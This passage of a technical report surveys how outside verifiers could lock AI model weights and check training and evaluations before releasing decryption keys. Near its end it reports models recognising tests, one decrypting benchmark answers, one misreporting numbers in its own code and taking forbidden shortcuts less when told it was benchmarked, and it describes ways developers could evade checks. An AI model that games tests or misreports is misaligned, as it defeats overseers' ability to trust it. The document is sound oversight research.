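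A newer scheme, the Weight Custody Manifest, comes closer to key withholding because the model's builder and a custodian both sign the release policy. The custodian runs the key service. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the scheme as an open specification in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration, however, is an ordinary Python program that uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic, not the hardware.

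Imran Siddique of OPAQUE ran that demonstration for the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The key service released the key to the approved software and withheld it from a modified version because that version's hash was not on the list. Siddique warns that an approved program may still contain a function that exports the weights.

### When the condition is compliance

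A key service can compare hashes to check in moments that a machine is running approved software on approved hardware, but the machine's current state doesn't show whether the developer followed the rules during months of training.

Key withholding also reverses the roles in the commercial schemes, where the model's developer writes the policy and the customer waits for the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise the risk of a policy change in connection with theft. That risk is much more direct when the developer is waiting for the key, because a developer that ran the key service in its own cloud account could approve itself, so someone else has to run the service. The developer will also want protection against the verifier adding conditions after training. A policy that both sides sign before training, as in the Weight Custody Manifest, would help with both problems if the key service accepted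 no other version.

The key service would then need the check results in a form it can test, such as a signed certificate that gives the hash of the weights and states which checks the model passed. *Attestable Audits* already produces something like this for safety tests, with a signature from the maker of the protected hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI chips could sign similar certificates stating which code and data produced a model, and they mention that a limited version exists as open-source software.

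*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a "promotion gate" that examines the claims and evidence accompanying a model, then allows, blocks or quarantines the model and records the decision. Quarantine would suit a model whose evidence is incomplete. The gate controls what enters a company's own systems but doesn't hold a decryption key, and it checks signatures only when they are present.

A rule for withholding the key might require three things before release: training and test certificates that both contain this model's hash, signed approval from the agreed parties, and an attestation from the device that will receive the key. Each condition has a published precedent, but the combination is an inference.

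*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a set of proposals for pausing AI development, describes "model locking", in which AI chips would encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body would assess the model's risks before issuing a decryption key. That body could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators, and several parties might have to authorise release jointly. This is probably the nearest published description of key withholding as a policy. However, the lock would not stop researchers from running the model inside the secured environment, so the laboratory could still misuse it internally, as the paper acknowledges. Release would also depend on a judgement about risk and would not require a check that the developer trained the model as promised.

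### The Mithril demonstration

The 2023 demonstration by Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute put an outside party in control of a working model. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a custodian that has a valuable model and a borrower that wants to run it on its own premises but is not trusted with the weights.

The custodian ships a server with a protected Intel processor and no model on it. When the borrower switches it on, the server contacts the custodian and sends an attestation. If the custodian accepts the attestation, the server and the custodian's machine agree on an encryption key, and the custodian sends the model. The demonstration used COVIDNet, a small medical model for recognising COVID-19 in images.

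The custodian also sets a query budget. Before each query, the borrower's server checks with the custodian's server that the user has queries left, and a user who runs out has to request more. To stop all use, the custodian turns off its server. The borrower's server then gets no approvals and rejects every query. Unplugging the network cable also blocks approvals, so the borrower can't keep using the model that way.

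The demonstration left out the hardest parts of key withholding, since the custodian had a readable model from the start and nobody checked how it had been trained. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) says the system was not necessarily deployable as it stood, because it ran on ordinary processors and some attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures. The demonstration did show that control over the model could continue after it arrived on the borrower's machine.

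### What control remains after release

The verifier loses control over the model once it gives the developer the key. If a whistleblower revealed two months later that the training data broke the rules, the verifier would have to rely on fines or sanctions. But one-time release is simple, and the key service can stay offline until it is needed, a precaution that Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for particularly risky models.

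The verifier keeps more control if it releases the key only into approved devices. Petrie and colleagues propose, as one possible rule, that a model trained with more than a set amount of computation could never move to a device without FlexHEG protection. The developer could use and sell such a model without ever having a readable copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a similar arrangement for security, and say the owner of a dangerous model may wish to keep the weights out of its own reach from the start of training. But the developer couldn't move the model to cheaper, unapproved chips, and its researchers could study the weights only with tools that the approved hardware allowed.

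Device-bound keys still don't expire, so the verifier also needs a renewable licence that lets a device use the key for a limited period. Petrie and colleagues argue that expiring permission is the only reliable remote off-switch, because a device's owner can block any shutdown signal. With a 30-day licence, a developer caught breaking the rules the day after renewal could keep using the model for 29 days. A shorter licence would reduce that time but make the developer more dependent on the verifier being available.

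The Weight Custody Manifest includes such licences, and a machine that doesn't renew its licence in time must stop running the model and wipe its key. Siddique cautions that a change of status in a Python program doesn't prove that a real machine has wiped its memory, and that the system needs a suitable source of time. Otherwise the owner could set the clock back.

Licences can also apply to the chip itself. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which thousands of small security blocks on a chip each hold an allowance that falls as the chip computes. The chip stops working when the allowance runs out, and the design needs no clock because it counts computation. Under another proposal, offline licensing, a chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells a product, Intel On Demand, that switches processor features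 on and off in a similar way.

A chip licence affects much more than a licence for a key. When it lapses, everything on the chip stops, including work unrelated to the disputed model. Ansari thinks the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political, because many states would not accept another party having that power over them. A licence for one model's key should be easier to accept, although a state that depended on the model might not see much difference.

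### Several signatures, or visibility without a veto

One response to that objection is to share the power to approve. Petrie and colleagues describe licences that need a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority or from all of them. If one signature is enough, a government can approve its own companies' models, so rival governments can't use the lock to restrain each other. If every government must sign, any of them could veto a model for unrelated reasons. A majority rule falls between the two, but in an agreement between two states it requires both signatures.

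Signatures have some advantages over key shares. A signed approval can name the model, the permitted devices and an expiry date, and it records who agreed, whereas a complete key opens the file for anyone who has it. But signatures don't fully record what the approvers have done. Petrie and colleagues point out that a government can show that a licence exists by producing it, but that proving it has never issued another is harder.

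Requiring several parties to approve a training run before it begins resembles the rule that two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. No prototype exists yet. Ansari rates the idea "speculative", the lowest of four feasibility ratings, and its open questions include how to choose the signatories and how much delay the approvals would add. The cryptographers' association was already using shared keys for its elections, so the cryptography exists, but nobody has connected such keys to a training cluster. A system that required signatures at the end of training would face most of the same questions, but the model would already be trained.

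States that won't give a rival any veto might prefer the option Baker and colleagues describe for chip licences, in which the verifier can only watch. A few of the developer's own chips would be able to approve licence requests, and the verifier would know which ones and monitor all communication with them.

Using this approach for decryption would bring back the copying problem if the approval chips gave the developer a readable key. If the chips could release the key only into approved devices, the model would stay inside those devices while the other states decided what to do. The developer would still depend on its approval chips, and anyone who sabotaged them could cut it off from its own model. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest keeping spare chips in highly secure locations.

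## Checking how the model was trained

Before anyone releases the key, the verifier must establish that the encrypted weights came from the declared code, data and amount of computation. It must also establish that the developer did no undeclared training, whether to build a second model or to improve the first.

Ruling out an undeclared run is harder, because even a perfect record of one run can't be used to show whether another took place elsewhere. The lock helps a little, because a secret model trained on locked chips would be encrypted and nobody would release its key. But a developer could still distill a secret model into the declared one, or carry out a secret run on older, unlocked chips.

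### The training transcript

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the weights, and every piece changes at each training step. The protocol that Shavit proposes uses those pieces as evidence:

1. During training, the developer keeps a transcript with the settings (including the random seed), the data in the order the model saw it, and regular checkpoints.
2. At random moments, each chip's built-in software briefly freezes the chip, copies its piece of the weights and logs a hash of the copy where the developer can't alter it. If the developer knew the schedule, it could load a harmless model just before each snapshot.
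3. For every logged hash, the developer gives the verifier the hash of the transcript that supposedly produced those weights.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random. They check each serial number against a register of owners, read the logged hashes and look for tampering.
5. The developer loads the actual transcript onto a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the transcript matches its hash and re-runs parts of the training.
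6. If the re-runs agree with the transcript, the cluster checks it against the rules, for example by searching the data for forbidden material, and reports only the results.

One piece of the weights is enough to identify a run because it contains millions or billions of numbers that another run would almost certainly not reproduce. Shavit thinks it would also be very hard to construct a false transcript that ends in the right numbers, but has no proof and leaves a provably secure method to later research.

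Shavit offers two ways to make forgery harder. The chips could log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when the developer can't yet know which weights the chips will record. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. But secret tests are hard to combine with key withholding, because a developer will want to know in advance which tests its model must pass to be unlocked.

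The inspections would be a large but plausible undertaking. If the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, achieving Shavit's 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of $10^{25}$ operations would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would require 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

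A locked cluster could supply some of this evidence. Its guarantee processors already encrypt every checkpoint leaving the cluster, so they could also sign a hash of each checkpoint and of the finished weights. That would link the encrypted file to the end of the transcript. However, the trusted cluster has to read the checkpoints to re-run any training, so the guarantee processors would have to give it the checkpoint keys and couldn't erase those keys until the checks were over. No published design seems to cover this step.

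### Re-running a random sample

Repeating the whole training run would cost as much as the original. Shavit instead adapts a method called proof-of-learning, which researchers devised in 2021 so that the owner of a model could prove having trained it. The verifier takes two neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, feeds in the recorded data and sees whether it arrives at the later one. Small rounding differences between chips mean that the two results rarely match exactly, so the verifier accepts the segment if

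$$\lVert W_{\text{reported}} - W_{\text{re-run}} \rVert < \varepsilon$$

where the left side is the distance between the two sets of weights and $\varepsilon$ is an agreed tolerance. (If the tolerance is too tight, honest developers fail, which is one source of disputes.)

If a fraction $f$ of the segments is false and the verifier checks $k$ of them, chosen independently at random, the probability of finding at least one false segment is

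$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^k$$

Suppose 1 per cent of the segments are false. Each check then has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a genuine segment, and the chance that 300 checks all do so is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. So 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. This doesn't depend on the length of the training run, so a run with ten times as many segments still needs only 300 checks.

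The amount of computation those checks take depends on how often the developer saved checkpoints. Hourly checkpoints over 54 days would give about 1,300 segments, and re-running 300 of them would repeat almost a quarter of the training. Checkpoints every eight minutes would give about 10,000 segments, and re-running 300 would repeat 3 per cent. But storing 10,000 copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 8 petabytes.

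Random sampling works badly against a developer that needs only one false segment. Suppose the developer trains model A on permitted data throughout, and model B on forbidden data for the first half and permitted data for the second. It then reports A's checkpoints for the first half and B's for the second. Every segment in this transcript is genuine except the one where the two runs join. If there are 10,000 segments, re-running 300 at random has a 3 per cent chance of finding the false one. For a 95 per cent chance, the verifier would have to re-run 9,500.

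### Cheap checks on every segment

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, addressed this problem with tests that take little enough computation to apply to every segment. The verifier then re-runs only the segments that look suspicious. Choi et al. call the goal proof-of-training-data, meaning evidence of which data produced a given set of weights.

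The simplest test measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints. A splice shows up as a sudden jump, since A and B are different models. The developer can hide the jump by inserting fake checkpoints that gradually blend A into B, so the verifier needs another test to catch those.

That test relies on memorisation. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the memorisation score is

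$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen documents} - \text{loss on } d$$

where loss is the model's prediction error. In the experiments, the average score for a batch of data peaked at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on it, and then slowly faded. Invented checkpoints don't have this peak, because no training produced them. A spliced transcript also gives itself away after the join, where the model has no lingering memory of the data it supposedly saw before. The verifier can detect these patterns by testing 1 per cent of the data.

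A more patient developer might look for a different dataset, or cleverly chosen starting weights, that would lead to the same finished model through apparently honest training. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues compute the random seed from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, H(d_n) \,\|\, r\big)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the documents, and $r$ is a short random number that lets the developer try several runs on the same data. The seed $s$ fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer changes one character in one document, the seed changes and so does the order of the whole dataset, which then no longer matches the memorisation pattern in the checkpoints.

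The new tests add about 1.3 per cent to the computation used for training, not counting any segments that the verifier re-runs. Most of the experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 18 checkpoints and 124 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The memorisation effect also appeared in models of up to 1 billion weights and grew stronger with size, although it weakened towards the end of training.

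Secretly added data is the hardest case, because a verifier can't test for documents it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added 5 per cent of undeclared computer code to a single segment, the memorisation test missed it, but the weights had moved suspiciously far. Re-running the segment confirmed the discrepancy. A developer could try to hide the extra movement by leaving out some of the declared data, so the researchers devised another memorisation test to detect omissions.

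They acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would still go undetected. Small direct edits to the weights would too, and a developer could use them to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. This limits which rules a transcript can help enforce. It could show fairly well that a model wasn't trained mainly on forbidden material, but not that it was never trained on a particular document.

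The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on for much of what their best models can do. In this stage, the model learns from its own attempts at a task, so there is no finished dataset from which to compute the seed.

### Making the computation add up

A transcript covers only the training that the developer declares. To look for other training, the verifier can compare the declared work with what the hardware could have done. Each chip, or the guarantee processor beside it, would issue a compute receipt, a signed record of which job it worked on and for how long. The receipts and the recorded idle time should add up to the total:

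$$\text{chips} \times \text{hours} = \text{declared work} + \text{idle time} + \text{unexplained time}$$

Unexplained time is where an undeclared run could hide.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a version of this that relies on company records. Each company would keep a database of all the chip-hours it uses, with details such as the type of work, the user, the model and the data. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development, since companies would then have strong reasons to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. For a company with a million chips, that would still be 60,000 chips, nearly four times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

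Some of this reporting has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company divides its computing power among different uses. The figures are self-reported, but the company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to internal systems and data.

Chip-hours also show only that a chip was busy, not how much it computed. Shavit takes an H100 to be capable of about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so 16,000 of them can do at most $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ a day. If they train for 68 days and the software uses 40 per cent of that capacity, they do about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, roughly what training Llama 3.1 405B took. If the developer claimed that its software used only 30 per cent, it could account for every chip-hour and still hide almost $10^{25}$ operations, which is about the threshold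 in the European Union's AI Act.

Replaying samples of the work would help because it can show how efficiently the software used the chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests comparing a simulation of the hardware with the output the cluster produced. It also describes a memory check in which the verifier fills a group of machines with random data and then demands randomly chosen parts of it at short notice. A machine that returns them fast enough has no room for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling the disks would take hours.

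None of this finds chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Shavit proposes covering those with an international register that tracks each chip from the factory to its owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training.

### Why a computing total is a weak measure

Even an exact total of the computation used in training would be a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also finds that better software lets developers reach the same capability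 with less computation.

A fixed cap therefore becomes looser every year. If, hypothetically, the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds a year, then two years from now $10^{26}$ operations would achieve what takes $9 \times 10^{26}$ today. A verifier could then confirm that a developer had respected the cap and release the key to the sort of model the cap was meant to prevent.

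Undeclared runs also become easier to hide. At 40 per cent efficiency, about 8,000 H100s could perform $10^{26}$ operations in a year, half as many as Meta's cluster had. By Shavit's figures, with ten million chips in the world, catching a run of about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations requires some 6,000 chip inspections a year, while catching one of $10^{25}$ requires about 77,000.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reads Anthropic's disclosure as very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. That may go too far. As a reply by the user Vladimir Nesov points out, Anthropic was describing most of its models, and the strongest may have used more. Kaplan also still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

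One alternative is to measure pretraining loss, the model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on this number. The trusted cluster could calculate it from a checkpoint without revealing the weights. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect what the model later learns from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. A verifier would probably want the total, the loss, evidence about data and training methods, and tests of the finished model's behaviour.

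### Proving the training without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it followed the rules while keeping its data, weights and code secret, and the two sides wouldn't need a trusted cluster. The obstacle has been the amount of computation required. Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that proving a training run would multiply the run's computation by about 500,000.

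Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that random sampling can bring this down to a few per cent. In their design, after the developer has published its commitment:

1. The verifier picks random documents from the committed dataset. The developer carries out one training step on them and proves that it used the committed starting weights and architecture.
2. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step and publish the hashes. Separate devices on the network cables hash the traffic between servers, so the developer can't invent hashes for a computation that never took place.
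3. The verifier signs a stretch of these hashes so that nobody can change them, and only then chooses which steps and values to examine.
4. The developer loads the saved weights, re-runs the chosen step, and proves that the values match the published hashes and follow from the declared operations.
5. Each proof also carries a running total of the computation, $F_t = F_{t-1} + F_{\text{step}}$. If the total exceeds the declared maximum, the developer can't produce a valid proof.

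The sampling formula applies here too, with individual numbers in place of training segments. For each result being checked, the developer proves that 4,605 randomly chosen values are correct. If 1 per cent of the values were false, the chance that the sample would miss all of them would be about one in $10^{20}$.

Some forms of cheating are easier to catch. Servers have to exchange data at every training step, so network devices can count the steps and the verifier can compare the count with the declared number. If a developer secretly trained on twice the declared data, about half its inputs would be missing from the committed dataset, and seven random checks would expose this with 99 per cent probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a limit on computation in these ways would cost only $15,000 to $25,000. Unfortunately, total computation is the least useful of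 the developer's claims for judging what the model can do.

The only training slowdown reported as measured comes from making the chips give exactly the same result every time, which the proofs require. For a 7-billion-weight Llama model trained on eight H100s, it was 1.6 per cent with passages of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 3.9 per cent with 4,096 and 8.2 per cent with 8,192. Longer passages would presumably slow training more, and so would splitting each layer across several chips, at least until someone writes faster communication software for it. The total overhead of 2 to 10 per cent for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B is an estimate.

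The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Mixture-of-experts models include some of the best-known large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. For reinforcement learning, the team suggests starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where a fixed rule can mark the answers.

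Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. The riskiest problem is proving that backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to adjust the weights, was done correctly for a language model with even a million weights. Nobody has done this in the number format that chips use, and failure would force a redesign.

In this scheme, the developer re-runs training steps from saved weights it can read. Withholding the key would prevent this on a locked cluster, so the protected hardware would have to re-run the steps and produce the proof.

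### Recording the traffic

The MIRI working paper relies on network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. The taps hash everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer stores the original traffic. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer must supply the data behind them to an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre. These computers re-run the work and check it against the rules.

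Much of the design is meant to let two rival states trust the result. The isolated set contains at least three systems, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and nothing leaves the set unless their answers match. Each system can use fast but untrusted AI chips for the re-run because the chips don't receive the answer the developer claimed, so a chip that has been tampered with can't simply return it. The only parts both sides need to inspect are simple ones, such as glass splitters that send the same light signal down two fibres.

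This could avoid much of the wait for new hardware. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, and the paper's goal is equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, costing less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. But the paper is a working draft, and nobody has built the system it describes.

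It also works better for models in use than for models in training. A few hundred chips can run a model for customers while exchanging little traffic with the outside. A training run needs either one perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on the very fast links inside it, and those taps could probably record only random samples.

Combining taps with the lock would take some care. If the guarantee processors encrypt all traffic between chips, a tap on those links would record only encrypted data, and the isolated computers would need the session keys to read it. The guarantee processors could avoid this by hashing the data before encrypting it, but both sides would then have to trust those processors, which the network-tap design tries to avoid.

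The verifier can analyze stored traffic again years later with better software, though by then the developer may already have the key.

### How long the checks would take

The verifier withholds the key for at least as long as the checks take after training ends. The table compares the methods for a run like Meta's, with 16,000 chips over 54 days. The first two delays are rough calculations that assume the checks run on a cluster of 1,000 similar chips and start only after training ends.

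| Method | Delay if all checks wait until the end | Cost | What the verifier learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running 300 of 10,000 segments | About 26 days | 3% of the training computation, plus storage | Only the results, if both sides trust the checking cluster | Researchers have fooled early versions |
| Memorisation and data-order checks | About 11 days, plus any re-runs | 1.3% of the training computation, plus any re-runs | Data, code and weights, unless a trusted cluster does the work | Tested on models of up to 1 billion weights |
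| Compute accounting | Short if the records are current, but up to a month with a round of chip inspections | Record-keeping and inspectors | How the developer uses its chips | Company records are possible now, signed receipts are not |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | About a week on 1,024 chips | 2–10% for training changes and about 0.3% for proofs (estimates) | The number of layers and the approximate size of the model | About three years away, if the open problems are solvable |
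| Network taps and replay | Depends on how many samples the verifier checks | Target of under 10% of the hardware cost | Hashes and a verdict | Working draft |

The one-week estimate for zero-knowledge proofs is the total time for a mix of checks that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest, ranging from 10,000 small checks at 20 seconds each to ten complete training steps at seven hours each. The estimate assumes a proving speed that they have yet to confirm, and it excludes the time for re-running the steps.

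The verifier could do most of this work during training. Each week, the developer could commit to the hashes from the past seven days, and the verifier could then choose its samples and check them. Re-running the segments from each week of training would take the 1,000 chips about three and a half days, so only the final week's segments would be left to check when training ended. The developer would also learn about a problem before it had paid for the rest of the run.

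Searching for undeclared runs is harder to speed up. A verifier that waited for a full round of Shavit's inspections would hold the key for up to 30 days, however quickly it checked the transcript. It could instead release the key once the declared run passed verification and rely on ordinary penalties if inspectors later found an undeclared one.

A national regulator could begin with transcripts, the less demanding checks and company records, since it can demand documents and punish false ones. It might then delay the key's release by only days. Two rival states would want zero-knowledge proofs or the network-tap design, because neither would show its data to the other, but they would have to wait for someone to build these tools.

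## Testing the finished model while it stays locked

Training records show what went into a model, but a rule about dangerous abilities depends on what the model can do. The verifier therefore has to run the model and examine its answers before releasing the key. It has to do this without copying the weights and, ideally, without showing the developer the questions.

Petrie and colleagues describe private tests of this kind as one use of FlexHEG hardware. Adapted to key withholding, a test might run like this:

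1. The two sides agree on the test program, the method of grading and what may leave the hardware, such as a single score. The verifier publishes a hash of its questions so that it can't change them later.
2. A protected machine attests to its hardware and software, and both sides check the attestation.
3. The key holders send the machine the decryption key, the developer sends the encrypted weights, and the verifier sends the encrypted questions.
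4. The machine decrypts everything in protected memory, runs the test and signs the result.
5. It sends out the result and wipes its memory.

If the developer knew the test questions, it could train the model on the answers, or train it to fail where the rule sets a maximum score. Questions also leak into training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models they examined.

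Sealed hardware also stops a model from looking up test answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which public web-research test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

### Working demonstrations

The prototype in *Attestable Audits* tested Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to four bits per weight, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The model ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's protected environment and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics chip. At that speed, a test that needed a million tokens of answers would take more than six days instead of about 80 minutes. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The protection itself only roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the increase came from using ordinary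 processors.

Graphics chips with confidential computing remove most of this slowdown. Petrie and colleagues mention an existing prototype of mutually private testing, and a 2024 pilot fits their description. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the nonprofit OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to run GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of a biology dataset inside a protected H100. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and running the model took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent most of the rest agreeing on the code. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot used only public material, so neither side had a secret to protect.

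In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which both sides had real secrets to protect (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Google's proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on one protected H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, drawn from a reserve that the consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test for content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

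The software also lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google would have had to rewrite too much of Gemini's code to meet this condition, so AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't inspect. Google's own service also signed and checked the attestation, which a rival state would be unlikely to accept.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of the 2026 pilot at under 5 per cent, a figure they took from NVIDIA and did not measure themselves. They published no scores, so outsiders cannot use the pilot to judge how safe Gemini is, but it is good evidence that two organisations can carry out such a test.

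The next step is to use larger models. A trillion weights at two bytes each would fill at least 25 H100s. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a research meeting in May, describes confidential computing as typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights are several terabytes. NVIDIA's protected 72-chip racks should make it easier to use confidential computing with models of this size.

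### Tying the result to the released model

The think tank IFP, the Institute for Progress, points out that current evaluations give little assurance that the evaluator tested the model in question, or that the developer left it unchanged afterwards. The signed certificate from *Attestable Audits* addresses the first problem. It has this simplified form:

$$C = \text{Sign}\big(H(\text{weights}),\; H(\text{test code and questions}),\; \text{score}\big)$$

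The testing machine would hash the weights it had decrypted and put that hash in the certificate. The key service would release the key only if the score met the rule and the hash matched the one the guarantee processors signed at the end of training.

*Attestable Audits* detects later changes to the weights by repeating the comparison each time the model is loaded. The protected machine that serves the model to customers hashes the weights and stops if the hash differs from the one in the certificate. This would work under key withholding if the verifier released the key only to approved devices.

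Even rounding the weights to save memory changes the hash, so a rounded model would fail the comparison. In *Attestable Audits*, protected hardware can do the rounding and certify that the smaller model came from the larger one. But the two models may perform differently. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the compressed Llama model answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly, while the uncompressed version, which could also take in more text at once, scored 58.9 per cent. A rule that set a maximum score of 55 per cent would have passed the compressed model and failed the uncompressed one. The verifier should therefore test the same weights it will unlock.

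A hash of the weights also does not cover the software around the model, such as its standing instructions, its filters and the tools it can use. If a model passes only because a filter blocks harmful answers, the certificate must include a hash of the filter too, and the key should go only to devices that run that filter.

### Score limits and judgements

| Example of a rule | Who decides | What has to leave the hardware |
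|---|---|---|
| The model scores below 40 per cent on an agreed test | A program | Pass or fail |
| At most 2 per cent of answers are harmful, as graded by an agreed program | A program, if both sides trust the grader | Pass or fail |
| The model is safe enough to release | People | Sample answers, and perhaps training records |

A program can check a test score against a limit without anyone seeing the answers. Petrie and colleagues suggest that FlexHEG devices could also run such tests at intervals during training and stop the training if the score passed a limit.

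Even a numerical rule needs careful drafting. In *Attestable Audits*, the same compressed model gave toxic answers in 2.4, 2.0 and 1.7 per cent of cases on three set-ups. The rates differed mainly because the model chose its words partly at random. A 2 per cent limit would have kept the model locked after the first result and released it after the third. A model with a true rate of 2 per cent will usually score between 0.8 and 3.2 per cent on 500 questions, and between 1.8 and 2.2 per cent on 20,000. The parties would have to agree on the number of questions and the margin for error before training.

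Baker and colleagues add that verifying that a model scored below a limit doesn't show that the limit addresses the danger. People have to judge that when they write the rule.

The third rule in the table requires a judgement about each model. Petrie and colleagues doubt that a program could check whether a model is "safe", because the word may be impossible to define precisely enough. As a fallback, they suggest letting a representative of the verifier study the records in a controlled room and leave with only what the representative remembers, while the developer watches for attempts to learn more than necessary. Later, an AI agent might do this work and report only its conclusion.

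The Gemini pilot also relied on AVERI's staff to decrypt and grade the answers, so much more than a score left the hardware. Access to the full answers can be useful. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) skimmed some cases that an automated grader had marked as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and at first took them for errors by the grader. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. A single score would have hidden both the misreporting and the doubt about the grader.

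If a model gives no harmful answers to 500 test questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or 6,000 failures in a million similar requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Someone has to decide how much of this risk is acceptable, and will want to see more than a pass or fail result first.

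### Models that perform differently in tests

Secret questions can still look like test questions. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Accuracy was the chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to close to the American level within a few months.

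Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, and the evidence on whether recognition changes their behaviour is mixed. peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts at one task, but in only 7 per cent when a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

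cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked recognition of a test to a specific choice the model made, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic doesn't report how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. For the earlier Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour.

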